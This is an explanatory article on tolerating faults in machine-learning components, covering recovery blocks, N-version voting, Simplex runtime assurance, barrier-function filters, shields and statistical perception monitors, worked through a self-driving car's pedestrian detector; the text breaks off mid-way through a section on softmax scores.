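# Runtime monitors and majority voting for tolerating faulty machine-learning components

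## Why learned components need fault tolerance

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that designs systems to keep delivering an acceptable service after a part goes wrong. Engineers developed it for computer hardware from the 1940s on, extended it to software in the 1970s, and now apply it to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. In one common design, a monitor checks the learned component while it runs and triggers a fallback when the output looks unusable. In another, several differently built versions do the same task and a voter combines their outputs.

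A car is travelling along a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Ten times a second, a neural network, the detector, lists the pedestrians in the newest image from a forward camera. The car covers 1.5 metres between images. A planner, which is ordinary software, brakes if a listed pedestrian is in the car's path. The detector will sometimes be wrong, and the designer has to keep the car safe when it is.

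### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates them. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

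The same chain of fault, error and failure repeats at every level of a system. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that then encounters people in winter clothes. The gap in the training data is the fault, and it stays dormant until someone in a winter coat steps into the road. The network then computes wrong internal values (an error) and does not report the pedestrian (a failure of the detector). For the car as a whole, the missed pedestrian is still only an error, which leads to a failure if the car does not brake. Fault tolerance has to prevent the detector's failure from causing the car to fail.

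Faults also differ in where they come from. Random hardware faults, such as a worn-out chip or a memory bit flipped by radiation, usually affect one device at a time. Engineers can measure how often they occur but cannot predict when. A systematic fault, such as the missing winter coats, lies in the design or the training, so every copy of the product has it from the first day, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

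### Three copies and a vote

The classical defence against random hardware faults is triple modular redundancy. Three identical units receive the same input and compute the same function, and a voter passes on whatever output at least two of them share. Suppose each unit fails with probability *p* during a mission, the units fail independently, and the voter itself works. The arrangement then fails only if two or three units fail:

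P(failure) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is one in a thousand, this comes to about three in a million, so two extra units and a voter reduce the probability of failure by a factor of more than three hundred.

The gain from voting depends entirely on the copies failing independently, and a design fault removes that independence. As Avižienis (1990) wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance*, "Copying software will also copy the dormant software faults". If a detector trained on summer data misses a woman in a padded coat, three copies of it on three separate computers will all miss her. The vote will be unanimous but wrong, and the probability of failure will be the same as for one copy.

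The best-known example of redundant copies failing together is the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501 on 4 June 1996, which De Florio (2000) recounts in *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications*. The rocket carried a primary and a backup inertial reference system, the unit that measures its motion, and both ran software reused from Ariane 4. One routine converted the horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The value had stayed below that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory but exceeded it on Ariane 5's, and the two units failed at almost the same time. The rocket's control system then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The system used a backup rather than majority voting, but adding a third copy and a vote would not have helped, because that copy would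 have overflowed too.

Identical copies can help against some design faults. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish "elusive" faults, which depend on a rare combination of internal state and external requests, from "solid" faults, which engineers can activate reproducibly. Returning to an earlier state and retrying often gets past an elusive fault, but tolerating a solid one requires redundant channels with separate designs. A trained network's faults are usually solid, since running it again on the same image gives the same mistake.

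### Two answers to design faults

De Florio considers Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle, probably the first to see that fault tolerance in hardware would not be enough. Randell started a project on software faults in 1971, according to his Newcastle University *Staff Profile* (Avižienis dates the start to 1970). *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues, 1974) describes an early result, a way of structuring programs so that they save restart information automatically. Randell then introduced the recovery block in a 1975 paper, as *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) confirms. The 1975 paper's abstract, reprinted in a later collection as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), gives the aim as coping with "residual design inadequacies" and not merely with hardware that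 occasionally malfunctions.

A recovery block contains a main program, one or more alternates that do the same job differently, and an acceptance test. The lecture notes *Backward error recovery* set out the procedure:

1. As the program runs, the system saves the old value of any outside variable that the block alters.
2. The main program runs, and the acceptance test checks its result.
3. If the result passes, the block ends.
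4. If it fails, the system restores the saved values and runs the next alternate, which faces the same test.
5. If no alternate passes, the block reports an error.

For a program that sorts a list, the test might check that the output is in order and has as many items as the input. The scheme is attractive because this test is far easier than sorting. The easy test is also the weak point, because the scheme accepts any wrong result that passes it.

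Algirdas Avižienis began work on N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming" and published it with Liming Chen in 1977 and 1978. Separate teams write two or more programs from one specification without talking to each other, using different languages and algorithms where practical. All the programs run, and a decision algorithm looks for a result that enough of them agree on. Avižienis traces the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended having separate "computers" (people, at the time) do the same computation, preferably by different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that if two differently arranged calculations agreed, one could be "quite secure" of the results.

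Babbage was too confident, because two methods can agree on a wrong answer and a majority of versions can outvote the one that is right. The founders of N-version programming were more careful. They called it a conjecture that independent teams would seldom make the same mistake, and later experiments on correlated errors tested it hard.

An acceptance test must be written for a particular task, so someone must be able to specify what an acceptable answer is. A decision algorithm compares outputs and does not need this specification, but it requires several complete programs. With only two versions, it can detect a disagreement but cannot resolve it, so the system must shut down safely or recover some other way.

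### What changes when the component is learned

Both schemes assume a specification. The acceptance test is part of it, and the independent teams all work from it. Nobody can write one for a pedestrian detector, because there is no definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. That is why engineers use a neural network. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification, but the data give the right answer only for the examples they contain.

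During testing, human labels show whether a pedestrian detector was right, but a monitor has no such labels on the road. To check that an image contains no pedestrian, the monitor would have to look for pedestrians itself, and a monitor that did so perfectly would make the detector unnecessary. Ferreira and colleagues warn against using the network's raw confidence score to detect failures, since a network can give a wrong output with high confidence.

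Errors are also tied to particular inputs. Successive images of a street are nearly the same, so whatever made the detector miss a pedestrian in a padded coat is likely to be in the next image too. A 1% error rate per image therefore does not mean that a pedestrian missed in one image will almost certainly be detected a tenth of a second later. If the detector misses her for two seconds, the car travels 30 metres.

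Designers narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as daylight and dry roads. Ariane 5 shows why this matters, since its velocity routine had worked well on the trajectories it was designed for. An ODD limits what a learned component will encounter, but designers still can't check everything inside those limits. The number of possible one-megapixel colour images, at three bytes per pixel, has more than seven million digits. Hardly any of those images are street scenes, but the street scenes still far outnumber the images in any test set, and Ferreira and colleagues call validation of the complete domain impossible. The padded coat can appear on a dry, bright December day. So can a dog, another of their examples, and a network trained without a category for dogs will give a wrong answer whichever category it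 chooses.

Even the best models make mistakes, as shown by the public leaderboard results in a 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues. On ImageNet, where the model names the object in a photograph, the top model was right on close to 91% of images. On COCO, a test of object detection, the best mean average precision (a score that falls for both missed objects and false detections) was about 63%. On Cityscapes, where the model labels each pixel of a street scene, the top score for overlap with the true regions was 84.5%. The top scores may have improved since the survey, but these were measured on test images assumed to come from the same distribution as the training images, which is the favourable case.

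The lecture notes *Dependability foundations* give a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ as a design target for aviation, and engineers usually state the requirement as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This can't be compared directly with a detector's error rate, which counts wrong answers per image, most of them harmless, but a rough conversion shows the size of the gap. At ten images a second, the car's detector gives 36,000 outputs an hour, of which 360 are wrong if its error rate is 1%. Suppose that one in a million of those wrong outputs leads to a death. There would then be a death about every 2,800 hours of driving, some 360,000 times the aviation target. Cars do not have to meet that target, and the one-in-a-million figure is invented, but even a much lower one would leave a gap that a few more points of accuracy would not close. Ordinary testing also could not show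 that a better network had closed it, because observing failures that rare would take an impractical number of test hours.

### The two arrangements

For a learned component, a monitor serves as the acceptance test and a fallback serves as the alternate. In the car, the detector produces a list from each new image. The monitor examines the image, the network's internal values, the list, or some combination of these, and either passes the list to the planner or raises an alarm. After an alarm, the fallback slows the car, stops it, or switches to a simpler controller that does not use the camera.

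A monitor can fail by missing a dangerous error or by raising a false alarm, which means rejecting a correct output. Its coverage is the share of dangerous errors it catches. Ferreira and colleagues regard simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, because a simple part is easier to make reliable. That advice is hard to follow for learned perception. A rule simple enough to trust may be of little use on images of padded coats, while a monitor that can handle such images may well be another trained network with its own gaps.

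The descendant of N-version programming runs several detectors in parallel. They might differ in network design, training data or sensor. Cheng and colleagues note that stereo cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can both reconstruct a scene in three dimensions, using different algorithms. A voter then applies a rule such as two out of three: if two detectors report a pedestrian at about the same place, the planner receives a pedestrian. Voting requires no description of what a pedestrian looks like, which is an advantage where no specification exists. It depends on diversity, the differences that make versions err on different inputs. If all three training sets lack winter coats, the versions share a common-cause failure, and the vote is no better than one among three copies of the same detector.

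The two arrangements overlap. Avižienis pointed out that recovery blocks and N-version software converge when the acceptance test independently computes the same output. A second detector that raises an alarm whenever it disagrees with the first can count as a monitor or as another version. The added parts can fail in either arrangement, so Avižienis and colleagues insist that fault-tolerance mechanisms need their own protection, such as a replicated voter.

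The arrangement a system needs depends partly on whether it can stop safely. A fail-safe system can go to a safe state after a fault and stay there. For a car on a quiet street at 15 m/s, braking to a halt is often safe, so a monitor that can command the brakes may be enough. A fail-operational system, such as an aircraft in flight, has to keep working, so it needs another component that can take over the task as well as an alarm. The same car may need to be fail-operational on a motorway, where stopping in the fast lane can cause a collision. Aerospace specifications combine the two requirements. De Florio explains that a "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" system keeps operating through two failures and behaves as a fail-safe system after that.

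## Monitors that check outputs against explicit safety rules

A designer can specify in metres and seconds what a car needs to stop in time, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. A monitor can therefore check whether the car could still avoid a collision after carrying out the planner's next command, without checking whether the detector is right. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex, runtime assurance or doer/checker. An unverified controller (the doer) proposes an action, and a simple, verified monitor (the checker) tests it. A switch then either passes the action on or gives control to a verified backup controller.

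### From a sorting program to an aircraft standard

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name Simplex to a 1998 paper by Seto and others. The idea became widely known through "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In slides about Sha's paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo interprets it to mean that reliability depends less on the diversity of the components than on having one simple, reliable core for the critical functions. N-version programming relies mainly on that diversity.

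In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify Bubble Sort, which is slow, but not a faster, more complicated program. They run the fast program behind a small verified layer that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The layer then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

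This design is a recovery block that also prevents an error its test would miss. A test that checks only the order and number of items would accept a list in which the program had replaced one item with another. Sha's layer makes that replacement impossible, so checking the order and number is sufficient.

A monitor can rarely test a control command completely, and Sha points out that there may be no way to determine whether a steering or braking command is correct. His monitor instead rejects any command that might take the system outside the backup's safety envelope, which is the region where the backup can stabilise the system. It allows every other command, even if it is incorrect. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one built on the older and simpler control laws of the 747. The aircraft should fly under the normal controller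 only where the secondary controller could also keep it stable.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the idea into requirements. The standards body ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. Its term for the unverified part is the "complex function", which may be a neural network, a commercial product without development records, or even a human pilot. Four verified parts surround it: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions (the backups). In each cycle they work as follows:

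1. The input manager discards or marks data outside the valid range, and checks measurements against one another using known models of how the system behaves.
2. The safety monitor compares the complex function's output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
3. While the threshold holds, the switch passes on the complex function's output.
4. Once the output or behaviour exceeds the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch passes on that function's output instead.
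5. The monitor may give control back when the complex function behaves acceptably again.

The parts around the network must meet the strict assurance requirements that the designer could not apply to the network itself. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that those parts need the same assurance level that the complex function's task would have required, which can be the highest level if the task is safety-critical. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat this verification after updating the controller. Neither they nor ASTM accept this as an excuse for a poor main controller.

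ASTM also requires the designer to compute where the arrangement works. For each recovery function *i*, let *D*(RF*ᵢ*) be the operating points at which engineers have shown that it keeps the system safe. For each monitor *j*, let *D*(M*ⱼ*) be the points at which they have shown that it detects misbehaviour. The protected region is the overlap of the two unions:

*D*(RTA) = ⋃*ᵢ* *D*(RF*ᵢ*) ∩ ⋃*ⱼ* *D*(M*ⱼ*)

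If a car's monitor works at up to 20 m/s in any weather, and engineers have verified the car's emergency braking only on dry roads, the protected region is dry roads at up to 20 m/s. ASTM allows use of the system only inside that region, which it calls "coverage". Here the term means a set of operating conditions, not the share of dangerous errors a monitor catches.

### When the switch has to happen

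A monitor that checks only whether the current state breaks a safety rule raises the alarm too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it has already left the safe set.

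Let *S* be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor runs once every control period. If it passes the proposed action now, it cannot intervene until the next check, and by then the system may be in any state that a permitted action can produce from the current state *x*. Call the set of those states *R*(*x*). The monitor may pass the action only if

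*R*(*x*) ⊆ *S*

The backup must still be able to keep the system safe after one more control period under the worst permitted action. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup immediately.

A system that starts in *S* therefore stays in *S*. When the condition holds, the next state is in *S*. When the condition fails, the backup takes over from the current state, which is in *S* because of the previous check. The argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it covers a badly trained network as well as a good one.

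For the car, suppose that a pedestrian is standing in its path. The car is travelling at *v* = 15 m/s, and the backup is a program that brakes at *a* = 6 m/s². The brakes take 0.2 s to respond, and the monitor runs every 0.1 s. The distance needed has three parts:

- braking: *v*²/2*a* = 15²/12 = 18.75 m
- brake response: 15 × 0.2 = 3 m
- one more control period: 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 m

The car travels 1.5 m between checks and the backup needs 21.75 m to stop it, so the monitor can pass the planner's command only if the pedestrian is at least 23.25 m away. If she is 23.3 m away, the monitor can pass the command, because she will be 21.8 m away at the next check and the backup can still stop the car 5 cm short of her. If she is 23.2 m away, the monitor has to brake now, because waiting for the next check would leave only 21.7 m.

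A real design needs more than 23.25 m, because that figure assumes the planner can do nothing worse than hold the car's speed. If the planner may accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could be moving at 15.3 m/s by the next check, and the total rises to about 24.1 m. If the pedestrian may walk towards the car at 1.5 m/s, she covers 4.2 m in the 2.8 seconds before the car stops. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, so a distance measurement that is 0.1 s old adds another 1.5 m.

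A monitor with access to the proposed command can check that command instead of assuming the worst one. The filter in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) predicts the state one time step ahead under the proposed command and uses the backup only if that state lies outside the safe set. This interferes less but relies on an accurate prediction. When no short formula like *v*²/2*a* describes the motion, the monitor can compute the reachable states while the system runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such real-time reachability analysis as a basis for switching, provided that the computation finishes in time.

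In ASTM's terms, the car's "predefined bounds" are the limits that the system must never cross, here a distance of zero. The trigger threshold is 23.25 m, and the recovery region lies between the two. The car can enter that region during normal operation of the safety system, but if it crosses the predefined bounds, the system has failed.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter shows how late a monitor can switch to a backup controller and still prevent a crash. The pilot is the unverified controller, and the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over at about 9,000 feet, during the dive, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the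 ground. A monitor with a much larger margin would also have saved him, but it would repeatedly take control from healthy pilots who fly low on purpose.

### Correcting the action instead of switching

A switch replaces the whole command, even when the command is only slightly unsafe. Some monitors instead change the command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues formulate the general task as keeping the actual input as close as possible to the desired one while keeping the system safe.

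Control barrier functions do this with a single number, *h*(*x*), that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter allows an action *u* only if the resulting rate of change of *h* satisfies

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*γh*(*x*)

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general form replaces *γh* with any suitable increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero.) The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. A system that starts with a positive margin therefore keeps one. In each control period the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed action nearest to the proposed one.

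For the car, leave out the delays and let *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, the distance to the pedestrian minus the braking distance. If *u* is the acceleration, then *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

With *γ* = 1 per second and a car travelling at 15 m/s, the filter forbids any acceleration at 33.75 m from the pedestrian. At 26.25 m it requires braking at 3 m/s² or more, and at 18.75 m it requires the full 6 m/s². The filter intervenes earlier than the switch but more gently. A larger *γ* makes it brake later and harder. The inequality holds in continuous time, so a computer that acts ten times a second needs extra margin, as it did with the switch.

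Hobbs and colleagues credit these filters with smooth corrections, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) object in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that safety filters need optimisation while the system runs and can cause chattering (rapid switching back and forth). They prefer Simplex but acknowledge that how freely it lets the main controller act depends on how large a safe region engineers can certify for the backup. Their design gives a mobile robot several certified backups and chooses among them as conditions change, so that the main controller can use a larger region. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when its main controller was trained to imitate demonstrations.

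Shields apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A program learning to drive by trying random actions would crash often. One way to build a shield is to start with a simplified model that has a finite number of states. The designer's program marks every crash state, then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

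In a toy version, a car is moving at 3 cells per step and can reduce its speed by 1 each step. If it brakes at once, it moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 free cells. If it holds its speed for one step before braking, it needs 6. With 3, 4 or 5 free cells ahead, the shield allows only braking. With 6 or more, it also allows the car to hold its speed, and the learner can explore any option the shield allows.

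The shield should probably stay in place after training, because a program whose bad proposals were always corrected may keep making them unless the designer penalised it for each correction. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the finite model. If the real car sometimes slows down less in a step than the model allows for, an action that the shield permits can still lead to a crash.

Another option is to request a new command from the learned planner. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a verified layer using lidar overrides the learned layer if that layer misses an obstacle. Perception Simplex can only order a full stop. In Synergistic Simplex, the verified layer first sends the planner the constraint that its command violated, such as the obstacle's position, and requests a new command. If the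 new command passes the same check, the car follows it and may steer round the obstacle. Otherwise, the verified layer applies its own safe action. The safety proof is short, because every action the car takes either has passed a sound check or is the verified layer's safe action. Replanning takes time, however, so a designer has to increase the switching distance to allow for it, by 1.5 m for each tenth of a second at 15 m/s.

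### Rules for perception outputs

The monitors described so far check commands. A designer can also write rules to check the detector's list, based on facts about bodies and motion that do not depend on training data.

One kind of rule checks whether a detected object's size and position are plausible. On a flat road, a monitor can calculate a pedestrian's distance from how high their feet appear in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone 1.7 m tall at 20 m appears 1,000 × 1.7/20 = 85 pixels tall. A bounding box 20 pixels tall at that distance would imply a person only 40 cm tall, which is implausible. A pedestrian floating above the road is also implausible. It is safer for the vehicle to slow down for an implausible box than to ignore it. A monitor that deletes every box implying a height below 1 m, for example, would also delete detections of toddlers.

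Temporal-consistency rules compare successive images. If the detector lists a pedestrian 25 m ahead and the car moves 1.5 m closer by the next image, she should then be about 23.5 m away. She can have moved about 0.3 m herself, so the monitor expects her between 23.2 and 23.8 m. If no pedestrian appears near that position and nothing has come between her and the camera, the detector has probably missed her. The monitor can keep her on the list for a while or raise an alarm.

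*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) develops rules of this kind for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway before take-off. A neural network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller steers from these two estimates. In a flight simulator, the researchers varied the starting position and heading, and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a chosen distance of the centreline.

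In clear weather at 9 a.m., almost no runs succeeded with a threshold of 30 feet. At 40 feet about half did, and runs that started left of the centreline did much better than those that started right of it. At 50 feet all of them succeeded. The researchers then kept the threshold at 40 feet and varied the time of day. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. and fell sharply outside those hours. The training images had all been bright, while early-morning images were darker and afternoon images showed the aircraft's own shadow. No rule about plausible outputs would have suggested those hours, so the experiment helps a designer decide when to trust the network at all.

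The rules themselves combine limits with time:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| While taxiing, speed stays between 0 and 5 m/s | Limits that always apply |
| Heading error stays within ±10°, except for excursions shorter than 2 s | Ignores brief glitches |
| No more than 3 glitches in 20 s | Catches a network that keeps failing briefly |
| A heading error above 10° lasts no longer than 10 s | Catches a steady drift off the runway |

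Longer time limits reduce false alarms but delay the monitor's response. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10° drifts almost 9 m sideways in ten seconds, which a wide runway may allow. The same tolerance would be dangerous in the car, because a rule that ignored dropouts of up to two seconds would let it travel 30 m, which is further than the switching distance of 23.25 m.

He and colleagues also designed a check for dirt on the camera lens. In simulation, a dark spot did little harm in much of the image but was dangerous near the horizon or the front wheel. Their monitor finds obstructions with a conventional algorithm, weighs each by the risk of the region it covers, and raises an alarm only if the risk persists. A monitor that reacted to any spot of a certain size would cause many more false alarms. The study reports no runs in which the monitor switched to a fallback,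 so it shows how to derive the rules but not how much safety they add.

The dirt check examines the camera, while the heading rules examine the network's output. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make a similar division in their safety argument templates, where a monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. A heading rule alone is weak because a network that wrongly reports an error of zero satisfies it. The pedestrian rules have the same gap. If the detector misses the woman in the padded coat in every image, no box has the wrong size and no pedestrian vanishes, so no rule is broken.

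### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee behind the switching condition is a mathematical proof, which assumes that someone can write down the safety property, that the backup works, and that the monitor has an accurate measurement of the state.

A pedestrian detector has no complete specification, but ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that every component has one. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated that only about half of the verification and testing methods the standard recommends remain usable without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the software.

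Simplex avoids much of this difficulty, because the rule "stop before reaching any solid object" needs only distances and speeds. But the property it checks is cruder. Perception Simplex checks whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, so it may stop for an object that a driver would run over. It also enforces nothing beyond that rule. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that safety filters for driving mostly check local conditions, such as collisions and road boundaries, and not whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. A car that obeys every local rule can therefore still drive into a restricted area.

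Rules that keep one vehicle safe do not necessarily keep several vehicles safe together. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a Distributed Simplex design in which each agent runs its own monitor and the safety of the group depends on how the local guarantees interact, which is much harder to reason about than a single agent's safety. For the car, the set *R*(*x*) has to include whatever other drivers might do in the next tenth of a second. The car will hardly move if the designer allows for every physically possible manoeuvre, but a proof that assumes lawful driving does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

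The backup can be much less capable than the main controller, but it has to work wherever the main controller operates. The car's backup assumes braking at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 37.5 m and the switching distance grows to 42 m. A monitor that still switches at 23.25 m will let the car reach the pedestrian at about 10 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha raise the same problem for physical failures in *RSimplex*. A worn brake or damaged wing changes how the system moves, and a backup designed for the intact system may not control the damaged one. Some systems have no safe stop, so choosing a fallback for them is a separate problem.

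Learned perception is most likely to break the assumption about the state. Suppose that the monitor calculates its distance from the detector's list, which is convenient because the planner already uses it. The detector misses the woman in the padded coat, so the list is empty and the software sets the distance to the nearest pedestrian to its maximum, say 200 m. The monitor compares 200 m with 23.25 m and passes the planner's command to hold the speed. It does the same every tenth of a second until the car hits her at 15 m/s, and it never records a violation. The proof is correct, but it assumes 200 m of free road ahead, which the car does not have.

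If the distance may be wrong by 2 m, the monitor can allow for this ordinary measurement error by switching at 25.25 m, but no margin covers a person who is missing from the list. The input checks that ASTM requires do not catch this omission by themselves, since an empty list is valid data with every value in range. A consistency check would help only if it compared the list with an independent measurement. ASTM also requires the recovery function to use only verified data, which rules out a raw pedestrian list from a neural network.

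Perception Simplex supplies an independent measurement. Its verified layer uses a conventional algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles, with no trained network. Bansal and colleagues explain that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be, and this limits how fast the car may go. Take invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 m. The lidar layer would then be certain to detect a person 1.7 m tall at up to 80 m, far beyond the 23.25 m that the car needs. An obstacle only 0.4 m tall would be certain to register only within 15 m. To stop within 15 m, with the same brakes and delays, the car could travel at no more than about 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). A designer who wants the guarantee to cover low obstacles must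 accept that speed limit.

The lidar layer lacks some useful information, such as where the lanes are, and without it the car may brake for obstacles beside its path. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that safety standards prohibit the verified layer from using learned outputs, but they argue for an exception under stated conditions. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show where information flows and where a fault could spread. They call a lane detector "independent" if it exchanges no information with the obstacle detector, so a fault in one cannot spread to the other. A list of obstacles refined from the obstacle detector's output is "downstream" of it, and any obstacle it missed will be missing from the refined list too.

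This test helps find the mistake in the 200 m example, where the monitor's distance depended on the detector it was supposed to check. It is less convincing as proof that two parts will not fail together. In Bansal and colleagues' example, lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor inputs, so low sun shining into a shared camera could make both fail at once, even though no arrow joins them.

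## Monitors that estimate when the component is likely to be wrong

The lidar layer in Perception Simplex can detect that something is in the road, but not what it is. Ferreira and colleagues show why this matters with an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measurement does not distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every object would stop far too often. The camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but only as pixel values, for which nobody can write a rule.

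In that case the monitor has to be statistical. Engineers collect examples, compute a score for each one from the image, the network's internal values or its output, and find out which scores usually go with correct answers. On the road, the monitor computes the same score for each new image and raises an alarm if it is unusual. The monitor can raise false alarms and miss errors, so the designer gets measured error rates instead of the proof that came with the switching condition.

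### Three targets

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why a traffic-sign detector in a European car might fail. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The network may also fail to learn another sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

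Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors in much the same way:

| Target | What the monitor checks | What it examines | Traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | Whether the stated operating conditions hold | Mostly other sensors, such as satellite positioning | A Chinese sign |
| Out of distribution (OOD) | Whether the input resembles the training data | The input | A rare European sign |
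| Out of model scope (OMS) | Whether this particular network is likely to be wrong | The network's internal values or output | A sign the network failed to learn |

An ODD monitor applies explicit rules, so engineers can verify it the same way as the monitors in the previous section. OOD and OMS monitors usually have to learn from data.

The term "out of model scope" comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer to input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer, the scope of the network is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

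*D_f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A perfect OMS monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. A real monitor can only approximate the set, because computing it on the road would require knowing the correct answers. The set is also specific to one network, so if engineers retrain the detector, the set changes and they may have to rebuild the monitor, even if the training data stay the same.

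Much of the literature calls methods that examine a network's internal values "OOD detectors". Dario and colleagues classify them as OMS monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

### How a monitor computes its score

The simplest OOD monitor in Dario and colleagues' study computes four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The engineers set it up as follows:

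1. They compute the four properties for every training image.
2. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a bounded range, to each property.
3. They mark off the most extreme values, for instance with a 1% quantile. This gives a lower limit *aⱼ* and an upper limit *bⱼ* for each property *pⱼ*.

On the road, the monitor accepts an image *x* only if

*aⱼ* ≤ *pⱼ*(*x*) ≤ *bⱼ* for all four properties.

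An image taken at dusk will probably fail the brightness check. The image of the woman in the padded coat, taken on a dry, bright December day, differs little in any of the four properties, so the monitor accepts it. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of simple image statistics, which can detect sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather but not subtle changes in what the image shows. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, may do better. It should reconstruct unfamiliar content badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. But the autoencoder may learn different features from the detector, and then the two will have trouble with different images.

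Other monitors examine the network's output. A classifier produces a raw score *zₖ*, called a logit, for each class *k*. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*)

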